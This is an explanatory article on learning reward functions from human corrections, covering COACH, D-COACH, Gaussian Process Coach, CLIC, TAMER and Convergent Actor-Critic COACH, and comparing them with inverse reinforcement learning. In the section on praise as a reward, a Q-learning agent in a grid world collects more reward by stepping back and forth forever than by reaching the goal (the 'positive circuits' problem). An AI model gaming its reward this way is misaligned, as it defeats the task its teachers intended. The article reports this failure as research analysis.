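# Learning reward functions from human corrections, compared with inverse reinforcement learning

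## Rewards, demonstrations and corrections

Reward learning methods are machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants a robot or program to achieve and express it as a reward function, which scores states, or states together with actions, by how desirable they are. One of the most established branches, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses demonstrations, which are complete runs of a task that a teacher performs as examples of good behaviour. Other methods use corrections, which are changes a teacher makes or advises while watching a learner try the task. Correcting a learner takes less skill than demonstrating the task. For example, someone who can't steer a drone through a doorway may still see that it is drifting left and say so.

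### Balancing a pole on a cart

In *Simultaneous learning of objective function and policy from interactive teaching with corrective feedback*, Celemin and Kober (2019) tested whether a non-expert's corrections contain enough information to build a reward function. They used a simulated cart and pole, where a controller pushes the cart back and forth along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright.

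The state is the situation at one instant, given here by the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An action is what the controller does next, here a push with some strength and direction. A policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state, such as pushing towards the side the pole leans to, and harder the further it leans. An episode is one run of the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of states in that run, usually with the actions. Celemin and Kober ended an episode after 5,000 time steps if the pole was still standing. The dynamics are the rules for how one state leads to the next, which for the cart involve gravity, friction and the masses of the cart and pole. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*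 that "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

If the reward is one point for every step the cart keeps the pole up, and γ is 1, a run of 1,200 steps has a return of 1,200. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return, typically without a model of the dynamics.

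Most of the work on corrections uses a reward of one particular shape, a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

The features φ are measured properties that a designer picks in advance, and the learner has to find the weights w. For the cart, two features could be how far the pole tilts and how far the cart has strayed from the middle of the track. Weights of −3 and −1 would then penalize a unit of tilt three times as much as a unit of straying. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes linear rewards as standard in both reinforcement learning and IRL. One advantage is that, without discounting, the return of a run is the same weighted sum applied to the run's feature totals, so two numbers are enough to calculate the return of 5,000 steps of balancing. However, the learner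 can never find a preference about something outside the feature list. Celemin and Kober write that researchers sometimes leave the action out of the features to avoid overfitting, especially when the teacher's body differs from the robot's.

### What a teacher can do

To demonstrate pole balancing, a teacher must be able to keep the pole up with a joystick for a whole run, which is hard.

A teacher who gives evaluative feedback judges how good the behaviour was without saying how to change it. The teacher might press a plus or minus button as the cart moves, or say that the last run was better than the one before.

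A correction adjusts the cart's present behaviour, for example "push harder" or "less to the left". Celemin and colleagues divide corrections into absolute ones, where the teacher supplies the action the learner should have taken, and relative ones, where the teacher gives only a direction. Relative corrections take less mental effort but carry less information, so the learner may need many of them. They also work only where actions vary continuously, since "a bit more" means nothing when the choice is between two buttons. However, the teacher does not need to know the right action to give them. Their survey describes experiments in which learners became better at the task than their teachers.

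An intervention is the moment when the teacher steps in, whatever correction follows. The literature uses the word in different ways. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), for example, equates interventions with absolute corrections, because in many robot systems the teacher steps in by taking over the controls. Separating the timing of an intervention from the content of the correction is useful because when the teacher steps in and when they stay quiet also provide information.

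*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes demonstrations from corrections. A demonstration does not depend on anything the learner did, and researchers generally assume that it is optimal by the teacher's own standard. A correction starts from an imperfect piece of the learner's behaviour, and researchers assume only that the changed version is better than the original, so it may still be poor.

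According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), evaluative feedback gives limited guidance about the best policy, so the robot has to explore more by itself, while corrections are more direct but rely more on human supervision. Celemin and colleagues note that one wrong punishment takes many further signals to undo, because it doesn't indicate what to do instead. A wrong correction is usually easier to undo, since a teacher who mistakenly advised "more" can just say "less".

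Two different methods share the acronym COACH. COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans trains a policy from advice to increase or decrease an action. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, learns instead from positive and negative evaluations. Celemin and colleagues call them COACHc and COACHe, respectively. From here on, COACH alone means the corrective advice method, and the name of the other is written in full.

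IRL starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that this requires a model of behaviour, meaning an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. Even with that link fixed, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. IRL overlaps with correction-based learning, and Celemin and Kober count some methods that learn from physical corrections as IRL.

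### Why a working policy is not enough

After a good teaching session the cart already balances its pole. It is fair to ask what a reward function would add.

The taught policy worked only in a narrow range of conditions. Celemin and Kober began every teaching episode from one of two fixed starting states, which differed only in the pole's initial angular velocity, so that the teacher could quickly learn what would go wrong in the first steps and correct it in time. The resulting policy could handle those starting states, but it failed to balance the pole in the first steps of the episode when the experimenters changed the cart's starting position or velocity, or doubled the mass of the cart or the pole.

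In their second task, a real robot arm with seven joints learned to keep a moving object in the centre of its camera image. The experimenters then locked two joints that the taught policy relied on. Changing the starting state cannot fix a policy that sends commands to locked joints. A reward based on where the object appears in the image still applies, because it doesn't depend on the joints. Reinforcement learning can then use that reward to find a new way of moving without further help from the teacher.

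An IRL experiment gives a cleaner measurement. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A policy copied from the demonstrations scored −58.8 on the altered ant, which did not move forward. A policy retrained on a reward inferred from the demonstrations scored 130.3, and the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. This was still well short of the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

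This advantage depends on conditions changing between training and use. On benchmarks where training and test conditions were the same, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between their method and one that learns only a policy. Reinforcement learning also needs many trials, which are slow and sometimes risky on physical machines. There is little reason to learn a reward function for a robot that will do one job in a fixed setting.

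One could also write the reward by hand. This is trivial for the cart (a point per step), which makes the cart a good test because there is an engineered reward to compare against. Celemin and Kober argue that for most tasks, designing a reward is harder than demonstrating the behaviour. Fu and colleagues give "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something difficult to specify.

### Reading a choice as evidence

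To get from a teacher's behaviour to a reward, a learner needs some assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one treats whatever the person did as a choice among options, made with a preference for higher reward and some noise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it a general form. If each option c corresponds to a trajectory with total reward R(c), then

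P(person picks c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where the sum runs over all the available options c′. The coefficient β stands for how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best option.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

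P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters.

Suppose a teacher watches two runs of the cart. Run A has a total tilt of 2 and a total straying of 5, and run B has a tilt of 4 and a straying of 4. The learner is considering two reward functions. The tilt reward subtracts 1 per unit of tilt and ignores straying, while the straying reward subtracts 1 per unit of straying and ignores tilt. With β = 1, the runs score −2 and −4 under the tilt reward, so a teacher with that goal would prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Under the straying reward, they score −5 and −4, and the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If the learner initially considered the two rewards equally likely and the teacher picks A, Bayes' rule gives the tilt reward a probability of 0.88/(0.88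 + 0.27), or about 77%.

The result of that calculation depends heavily on β. With β = 5, the same single judgement raises the probability of the tilt reward above 99%, but with β = 0.1 the probability is only about 54%. A learner that assumes too high a β will treat a teacher's accidental input as near-proof. The teacher's choices alone cannot determine β, because doubling β has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every reward.

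Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of human input fit this model once someone specifies the options. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have performed. Pushing a robot arm off its planned path is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, each of which corresponds to a smoothly deformed version of the original path. Switching the robot off is a choice between its stopping now and its carrying on. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same model with a linear reward, and treats a correction as a local comparison between the improved trajectory and the learner's own.

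The options a person could choose from determine what a learner can infer from their choice, and these options differ between demonstrations and corrections. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal on a grid with a rug in the way. A demonstration rules out rewards under which walking on the rug is good, and also rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, since the demonstrator could have ended up elsewhere. A correction gives similar information about the rug but none about the goal, because every path the person could have produced by correcting still ended at the goal. Nobody observes the options a person had in mind, so a learner that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

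COACH advice is harder to treat as a comparison between trajectories. "Push harder" does not specify an alternative trajectory, and the cart has no planned path for the advice to deform. A further step is needed to turn a session of such remarks into comparisons between runs.

### What counts as recovering the objective

Papers in this field often claim to recover a person's objective, and the phrase covers at least three different achievements.

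The most literal goal is to match the true reward's value in every state. This is demanding and usually more than anyone needs. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that to compute an optimal policy, it is enough to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

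A reward can have the same optimal policies as the true reward and still fail in practice. Suppose a reward for the cart gives one point if the pole is still up at step 5,000 and nothing otherwise. If balancing for all 5,000 steps is possible, this reward has the same optimal policies as the point-per-step reward. But a beginner whose pole falls after 40 steps would receive only zeros and have nothing to learn from. The optimal policies can also stop matching when the dynamics change. In a toy problem with 16 states, Fu and colleagues learned a reward over states and actions that was valid in the original environment. After they changed the dynamics, a policy optimised for that reward did only marginally better than random choice, while a reward that depended on the state alone still led to optimal performance.

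In the remaining, practical sense, a learner has recovered the objective if reinforcement learning on the recovered reward produces good behaviour. This is the test that matters for rewards learned from corrections, because the reason for wanting a reward was to retrain without the teacher. A learned reward's closeness to the true reward is a poor predictor of how well agents trained on it will perform. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of human feedback in ten environments, trained reward models on each kind, and compared how well the models correlated with the true reward and how well agents trained on them performed. In one environment, a simulated ant, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. In another, a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert level on rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one, particularly rewards learned from demonstrations. All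 of this feedback came from software, and the simulated corrections were whole segments of expert behaviour, which are much richer than a COACH teacher's "more" or "less". The finding about correlation does not seem to depend on this.

Villin and colleagues measure the behaviour a recovered reward produces by its shortfall on the true reward. This is the best value achievable under the true reward minus the value, under that same reward, of the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward. Celemin and Kober compare against the engineered reward, and train agents on it as well as on the recovered rewards. The comparison is necessary because reinforcement learning can fail for reasons unrelated to the recovered reward, such as too few episodes or a badly tuned algorithm. If agents trained on the engineered reward also drop the pole, the failure can't be attributed to the recovered reward.

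## Running a teaching session with COACH

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COACH in 2015 for tasks where an action is a quantity, such as a force or a steering angle. The teacher watches the learner act and can signal "increase" or "decrease", usually by pressing one of two keys. Each signal changes the policy slightly, and the change takes effect at the next time step.

### One correction, step by step

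COACH keeps two functions of the state s, both weighted sums of the same features f(s):

π(s) = θ · f(s)

H(s) = ψ · f(s)

The policy has weights θ. A second model, H, has weights ψ and predicts the advice the teacher would give in a given state. H is close to +1 where the teacher has kept asking for more, close to −1 where the teacher has kept asking for less, and close to 0 where the advice has gone both ways or there has been none. The state features are meant for choosing an action and need not be the ones a reward function would use.

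At every time step:

1. The learner observes the state s and performs the action π(s).
2. The teacher signals h = +1 (increase) or h = −1 (decrease), or does nothing, which counts as h = 0.
3. If h = 0, both functions stay as they are and the session moves on.
4. Otherwise COACH moves its prediction towards the advice: ψ ← ψ + β(h − H(s)) f(s), where β is the learning rate of the feedback model.
5. The size of the new prediction becomes the learning rate of the policy: α = |H(s)|.
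6. The policy shifts in the advised direction: θ ← θ + α·h·e·f(s).

The teacher indicates which way the action was wrong but not by how much, so COACH uses a constant e as the assumed size of the error and takes one gradient descent step on the squared error.

Suppose there is a single feature that always equals 1, so that θ is simply the action. Let e = 1, β = 0.3, and let both θ and H start at 0. The teacher says "more" twice and then "less" three times. Following the order of steps in Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, the session runs like this:

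| Advice | H before | H after | Change in action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.300 | +0.300 | 0.300 |
| +1 | 0.300 | 0.510 | +0.510 | 0.810 |
| −1 | 0.510 | 0.057 | −0.057 | 0.753 |
| −1 | 0.057 | −0.260 | −0.260 | 0.493 |
| −1 | −0.260 | −0.482 | −0.482 | 0.011 |

The second "more" has a larger effect than the first because the two agree. The first "less" contradicts the earlier signals, so it barely changes the action. This is useful if the teacher hit the wrong key or is fine-tuning an action that is nearly right. A teacher who wants to go back has to repeat the correction, and here it takes three "less" signals to undo two "more" signals.

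Some versions add a constant to the learning rate. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) uses α = |H(s)| + c to keep the rate from reaching zero. Its algorithm listing computes H before updating it. Taken literally, that order makes the constant essential, because H is 0 at the first piece of advice, which would otherwise have no effect. It also means that when advice contradicts earlier advice, the next step shrinks rather than the current one.

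### Advice that arrives late

If the cart runs at 20 steps a second, a teacher who takes 0.4 seconds to react is commenting on a push from eight steps ago. By the time the correction arrives, the pole may be swinging the other way, so applying "push harder" to the current state could make things worse.

COACH handles this by spreading each signal over the recent past. The designer supplies a probability density p for the teacher's reaction time, measured in time steps. The weight for the state k steps ago is the probability that the delay falls in that interval:

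cₖ = ∫ p(x) dx, from k − 1 to k

COACH then replaces f(s) in both updates with a weighted sum of past states' features, Σ cₖ f(sₜ₋ₖ). The idea comes from TAMER, a method that learns from evaluative feedback. The weighted sum may be unnecessary at around one step per second, because the teacher can respond to each action individually.

### Choices before the session

The error size e sets how far one keypress moves the action. COACH's developers started with half the range of the action and adjusted it for each task. If the cart can push with up to 10 newtons in either direction, e starts at 10, and with the learning rate of 0.3 from the example, the first "harder" would add 3 newtons. If e is too large, the teacher overshoots and has to keep reversing. If it is too small, the teacher has to press the same key many times.

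The features determine where else a correction applies. The original COACH uses radial basis functions, which peak at one point in the state space and fade with distance, so a correction changes the action most in the current state and less in states further away. The developers used a grid with four functions along each of the cart's four state variables, which gave 4⁴ = 256 features. The same grid over eight variables would need 65,536.

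A designer must also decide what the keys mean. It is hard to judge by eye whether a motorised pendulum needs less voltage, so the developers let people give corrections as "further left" or "further up" and translated these into voltage with a model of how the pendulum moves.

Varied starting states give broader coverage, but the teacher has to react to less familiar situations. Celemin and Kober used two fixed starts, which made teaching easier but produced a policy that failed elsewhere. In a simulated driving task, Pérez-Dattari and his co-authors started the vehicle at one of two points on the road, chosen at random, with some noise added.

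### How well the original method works

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar tested COACH on four standard control problems and on a humanoid football robot learning to dribble. They compared it with classical reinforcement learning, other interactive methods (including some based on evaluative feedback), and people trying to operate the systems themselves. They reported that COACH learned faster and reached better final performance in every experiment. Celemin's doctoral thesis, *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018), reports that learning was between 3 and more than 40 times faster, depending on the problem. That range covers several rival techniques and several versions of COACH, so it does not isolate the advantage of corrections over evaluative feedback.

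In later experiments by COACH's developers, participants scored much higher by teaching a system than by controlling it by hand, even though they had practised and only their best attempt by hand was counted. A cart-pole task gave one point per step, minus the cart's distance from the centre, for a maximum of 5,000. Participants scored 249 by hand and 4,576 by teaching. On a real pendulum that had to be swung upright and held there, with a maximum of about 500, they scored 68 by hand and 391 by teaching, and nobody managed to balance it by hand. These people could not have produced the useful demonstration that IRL would have needed from them.

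The claim about final performance is weaker. On the same pendulum, plain reinforcement learning needed seven times as many episodes to match the policies people had taught in 20 episodes, but it then surpassed them. Corrections get a learner to a good policy quickly, but the teacher's ability to spot errors limits how good that policy becomes.

### Combining advice with an existing reward

If a reward function already exists, COACH can speed up reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. The thesis describes two ways to combine COACH with policy search, a form of reinforcement learning. Policy search tries variations of the policy's weights, scores each one over a whole episode, and moves the weights towards the variations that scored well.

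In the sequential version, the teacher corrects the learner until they can no longer improve it, and then policy search takes over. In the simultaneous version, the teacher's corrections supply the variations for policy search. Each episode starts with the previous episode's final weights, so the teacher sees steady progress rather than a series of random changes. After ten episodes, policy search averages the ten sets of weights, giving more influence to those that scored better. If the teacher has been making the policy worse, this averaging pulls it back towards its earlier state.

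Five participants taught the cart-pole task this way. Every method that used their advice converged about five times faster than policy search alone, and both combinations of COACH and policy search ended with better policies than either method alone. On a small robot arm learning to reach given points, the combinations had an average error of 7 mm, 40% less than COACH alone. People judge depth poorly by eye, but the reward measured the distance directly.

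The reward function contained information the teacher couldn't supply. But engineers had to write the function, and for the arm they also needed a way to measure where its tip was.

### Deep networks

Hand-made features rule out learning from camera images, where the state is thousands of pixel values. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) introduced D-COACH, which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network.

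D-COACH does not use the human feedback model H. It turns each correction into a training example that pairs the state with the target action a + h·e, and stores the example in a buffer. The network trains immediately on each new example, then on a random batch from the buffer, and on further batches every ten time steps. Repeated training replaces the adaptive learning rate, since a direction the teacher has frequently advised appears in many stored examples.

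With a simulated teacher, D-COACH learned more using the buffer when 20% of the advice was wrong than it did without the buffer when all the advice was correct.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also tried a racing game in which the learner sees only the image of the track. Each key changed several quantities at once, so "forward" meant more acceleration and less braking. After about 75 minutes of advice from an experienced teacher, the policy averaged 903 points, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The best reinforcement learning method they listed had scored 906, and the next best, an unpublished algorithm, had scored 838. They used the same approach to teach a small real robot to drive along a road using its onboard camera.

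For the 2018 version, someone had to record images of the task before any teaching could begin. The designers used these images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short description and reconstructs it. In 2019 Pérez-Dattari and colleagues trained the autoencoder during the teaching session itself, on the images that came with the corrections. Ten participants taught both versions. The 2019 version reduced the participants' time by about 45% in the racing game and by more than 80% in a road-driving task. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm made no visible progress on either task in the same 20 minutes. The experimenters ran the simulators at real-time speed because a physical robot can't be sped up. If the task can be simulated faster than real time, the comparison is less favourable to the human teacher.

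### Gaussian processes

Wout and colleagues kept the small state spaces but removed the hand-made features. Their Gaussian Process Coach (GPC) represents the policy as a Gaussian process, a model that interpolates between stored examples and gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from them. A second Gaussian process predicts the teacher's advice from both the state and the action, unlike H in COACH, which uses only the state.

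This gives a different learning rate:

r = σ_policy(s) + σ_advice(s, a) + c

where each σ is the uncertainty of one model and c is a constant. After a correction, the new action is a + r·h, so there is no separate error size to choose. If the teacher keeps saying "more", the action moves into values that the teacher has not yet commented on, the uncertainty stays high and the steps stay large. Once the teacher starts alternating, the action returns to values with advice nearby, and the steps shrink.

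GPC also takes a large step after the first correction in a new state, whereas COACH starts with a small one. With simulated teachers, GPC learned faster than COACH on a pendulum, the cart-pole task and a simulated lunar lander. But when four people taught each method without knowing which one they were using, both methods reached top performance on the pendulum and the cart-pole task, with no statistically significant difference between them. Wout and colleagues suggest that people adapt to the learner, for example by pressing the key several times when one correction has too little effect. Simulated teachers don't do this, so simulations may exaggerate COACH's weaknesses.

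COACH failed on the lunar lander with both kinds of teacher. Its features required 24 hand-picked settings (a lower bound, an upper bound and a spacing for each state variable), and the experimenters could not find values that worked.

### Corrections as sets of acceptable actions

D-COACH's buffer stores targets that can become outdated as the learner improves. Suppose the learner steers at 0.2, the teacher says "more", and e is 0.2, so the buffer stores a target of 0.4. Twenty corrections later, the learner correctly steers at 0.8, but each time the old example comes up, training pulls the steering back towards 0.4. The teacher said only that 0.2 was too low, not that 0.4 was correct. D-COACH limits the damage by keeping the buffer short, and GPC by overwriting the most similar old example when it already has data near the present state, but both methods discard true advice.

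*From Action Labels to Sets* introduces CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), which stores the same corrections but interprets them differently. A correction consists of the robot's action aʳ and the suggested action aʰ, which for relative advice is aʳ + e·h. In its simplest form, CLIC takes the correction to mean that a good action is closer to aʰ than to aʳ. In the steering example, this means any action above 0.3. Steering at 0.8 satisfies this, so the old correction no longer pulls the policy back.

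When the action has several dimensions, "closer to aʰ" covers half of all possible actions, which is too vague to help much. CLIC therefore intersects several such half-spaces into a region that approximates a cone opening in the advised direction. The designer chooses a wider cone if the teacher's sense of direction is unreliable. If the teacher takes over the controls and supplies a full action, CLIC can instead use a ball around that action.

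Training then increases the probability that the policy chooses an action inside the region. For each correction, CLIC builds a target distribution by taking the current policy and reweighting every action by how well it fits the region:

target(a | s) ∝ P(a is in the region) × π(a | s)

The policy moves towards this target. Starting from the current policy matters because the region also contains bad actions. A variant that treated all actions in the region as equally good performed much worse.

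Further corrections in the same state shrink the region. In the limit, what remains provably contains only optimal actions if the policy keeps some chance of choosing actions from the remaining region, the teacher has some chance of correcting any bad action, and every region includes at least one optimal action. The proof covers repeated corrections in exactly the same state, which almost never happen with continuous states, so in practice CLIC relies on the network to generalize between similar states.

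The experiments used a scripted expert as the teacher. With relative corrections, the success rates on four simulated robot-arm tasks were:

| Task | D-COACH | CLIC, simple policy | CLIC, flexible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Square | 24% | 7% | 94% |
| Picking up a can | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Lifting with two arms | 12% | 92% | 96% |
| Average | 39% | 65% | 93% |

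The simple policy outputs a single action plus fixed noise, while the flexible one can represent several separate good actions in the same state. D-COACH also outputs a single action, so comparing the first two columns is the fairest test of the new reading of corrections. That reading helped on three tasks and hurt on one, Square, and much of the overall gain came from the flexible policy. But flexibility alone was not enough. Diffusion Policy, a widely used flexible method that treats every suggested action as an exact target, averaged under 2% on the same advice. CLIC also averaged under 2% when the experimenters gave it balls instead of cones, because a small ball around a slightly improved action excludes the best action.

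People taught CLIC to insert a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one with a real robot arm by taking over the controls. CLIC succeeded 80% of the time from ten difficult starting positions, compared with 30% for Diffusion Policy trained on the same data. People also used relative corrections to teach the arm to catch a swinging or moving ball, a task too fast to demonstrate with the available controls. By the end of training, the arm caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts.

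Like CLIC, COACH does not update the policy when the teacher stays silent, whether the teacher approves or is distracted.

### Why none of this gives a reward function

At the end of a session, COACH has a policy and a predictor of advice, H. The policy gives an action for each state but no score. H gives a number for each state, but for several reasons this number does not work as a reward.

The sign of H indicates the direction in which the action should be corrected, not how desirable the state is. If the engineers relabelled the cart's controls so that a positive force pushed left instead of right, every value of H would change sign, even though the teacher's goal would be the same.

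Ignoring the sign and penalizing |H| doesn't help, even if the teacher corrects more where things go badly, because H changes only when the teacher gives advice. In the one-feature example, three "more" signals in a row bring H to 0.66, and it stays there if the action is then right and the teacher stops giving advice. The penalty would then apply to a state where the policy is now correct, while a state that the learner never visited would get a perfect score of 0. A pole falling beyond rescue could also score 0, because no push would help and the teacher has no advice to give.

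The later versions have the same limit. CLIC's flexible policy assigns each action an energy E(s, a) and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−E(s, a)). Adding the same amount to the energy of every action in a state leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the energies rank actions within a state but cannot be used to judge whether one state is better than another, such as an upright pole versus a fallen one.

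Reinforcement learning needs a comparison between states to retrain a robot whose joints have locked. A separate method, such as SOAP (Simultaneous Objective and Policy learning), must compute this comparison from the episodes recorded in a COACH session.

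## Using the teacher's signal itself as the reward

The quickest way to get a reward from a teacher is to pass each signal straight to a reinforcement learning algorithm. A plus or minus for good or bad behaviour already looks like a reward, and an interruption could count as a penalty. COACH's "more" and "less" are unsuitable because they give the direction of a change rather than a score.

### Praise as a reward

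MacGlashan and colleagues tried this with simulated teachers on an 8-by-5 grid. The learner started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same long side without entering the six cells between them. It used Q-learning, which estimates the discounted return that will follow each action in each state.

Q-learning did well when the teacher gave +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 everywhere else. It failed when the teacher also gave +1 for every correct move, because the learner could then get more reward by never reaching the goal. The shortest safe route takes nine moves, so it earns +1 for each of the first eight and +5 for the last. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, that is worth about 12, while stepping forward for +1 and back for 0 forever is worth about 50.

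Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and trace it to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. Stronger discounting helps, because with a discount factor of 0.5 the loop is worth 1.3 and the route 2.0. But the learner then hardly considers anything more than a few steps ahead, so the teacher has to consider the longer-term consequences for it.

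Praise can work as a reward if the task has no end. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers a teacher who gives 1 for each correct action and 0 for any other. Over an unending run, the learner gets the highest total by acting correctly every time. No loop can earn more, unlike in the grid, where the praise stopped at the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues also mention two practical successes with human feedback as reward: a controller for a prosthetic arm and a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room.

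### TAMER

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids loops by never adding up the teacher's signals. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive teacher considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. The judgement is therefore a label for that action, and the learner can predict it with ordinary supervised learning.

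The model M(s, a) predicts the evaluation the teacher would give to action a in state s. In its linear form, it is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s, a). At each step:

1. The learner takes the action with the highest predicted evaluation.
2. If the teacher gives an evaluation h, the learner corrects its prediction: w ← w + α(h − M(s, a)) φ(s, a), where α is the learning rate.
3. If the teacher stays silent, the model doesn't change, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention.

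The predictions don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the actions in each state correctly. In many tasks, the learner also needs no separate way to explore, since repeated punishment lowers an action's prediction until another action ranks higher. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people taught a program to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game. The best programs that learned without a teacher took about ten times as long.

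TAMER produces a function that scores states and actions, but Knox and Stone say this function is not an exact replacement for a reward function. It already defines a policy, and it reflects the teacher's assumptions about what each action will lead to, so it can't help a robot with locked joints find a new way to move.

The method also works best if the teacher's standard stays the same. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers expect more as the learner improves, but they had not tested this.

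### People judge an action against the learner's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested it with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The experimenters told participants which kind of dog they were starting with. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, where zero meant doing nothing and the two sides had labels such as scolding and treats.

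The dog actually followed a script and ignored the ratings. Every dog was alright in the third and last episode, and only the first two episodes differed. These are the ratings for the first step of the last episode:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog was improving | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright, so the dog was steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
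| Good, so the dog was getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had previously done worse and to punish the same step otherwise. The improving group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that teachers give less praise over time, but fatigue could have caused that decline. Here all three groups went through the same number of episodes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference.

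The results don't fit a pure judgement of improvement either, because people would then have scored the steady dog about 0 and the worsening dog lowest. They punished the steady dog at least as much as the worsening one, so they probably also had some fixed standard in mind.

A small example shows why this is a problem for reward learning. Suppose the pole on the cart leans to the right, and the learner can either push right or wait. Pushing leads to 10 more points and waiting leads to none, whatever the learner does afterwards. The teacher judges each action by how much better it is than the learner's average in that state:

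| How often the learner pushes | Average points | Judgement of pushing | Judgement of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 2 | +8 | −2 |
| 50% of the time | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Always | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The teacher praises pushing early on and later stays silent, so a fixed reward for pushing in this state can't match both the early 8 and the later 0. A model fitted to the whole session would settle on a value in between that depends on how long the teacher kept going. A model that ignores silence, as TAMER's does, would still assign pushing some reward because of the early praise.

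The gap between pushing and waiting is 10 in every row, so the judgements always rank the two actions correctly. But, like CLIC's energies, they can't be used to compare one state with another. Once the learner is perfect, the teacher stays silent after the best action in every state.

### Convergent Actor-Critic COACH

The judgements in the example have a name in reinforcement learning. The advantage of an action is

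A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. Actor-critic algorithms improve a policy, the actor, using advantages estimated by a second model, the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed letting the teacher take the critic's place. Their method, Convergent Actor-Critic COACH, updates the policy's weights θ after each piece of feedback f:

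θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying some actions more often than others. When the teacher is silent, f = 0 and the policy doesn't change, which is appropriate when there is nothing left to improve.

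If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum. But the teacher can't see the policy's action probabilities and has to estimate them by watching the agent.

For robots that act many times a second, the method assumes a fixed reaction delay and keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one signal can adjust several of them. The grid experiment compared the method with Q-learning and TAMER, running each combination 99 times:

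| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | Convergent Actor-Critic COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Praise for each correct action | Failed | Slightly the best | Good |
| Advantage | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The argument for Convergent Actor-Critic COACH therefore depends on the dog experiment, which only partly supports advantage feedback.

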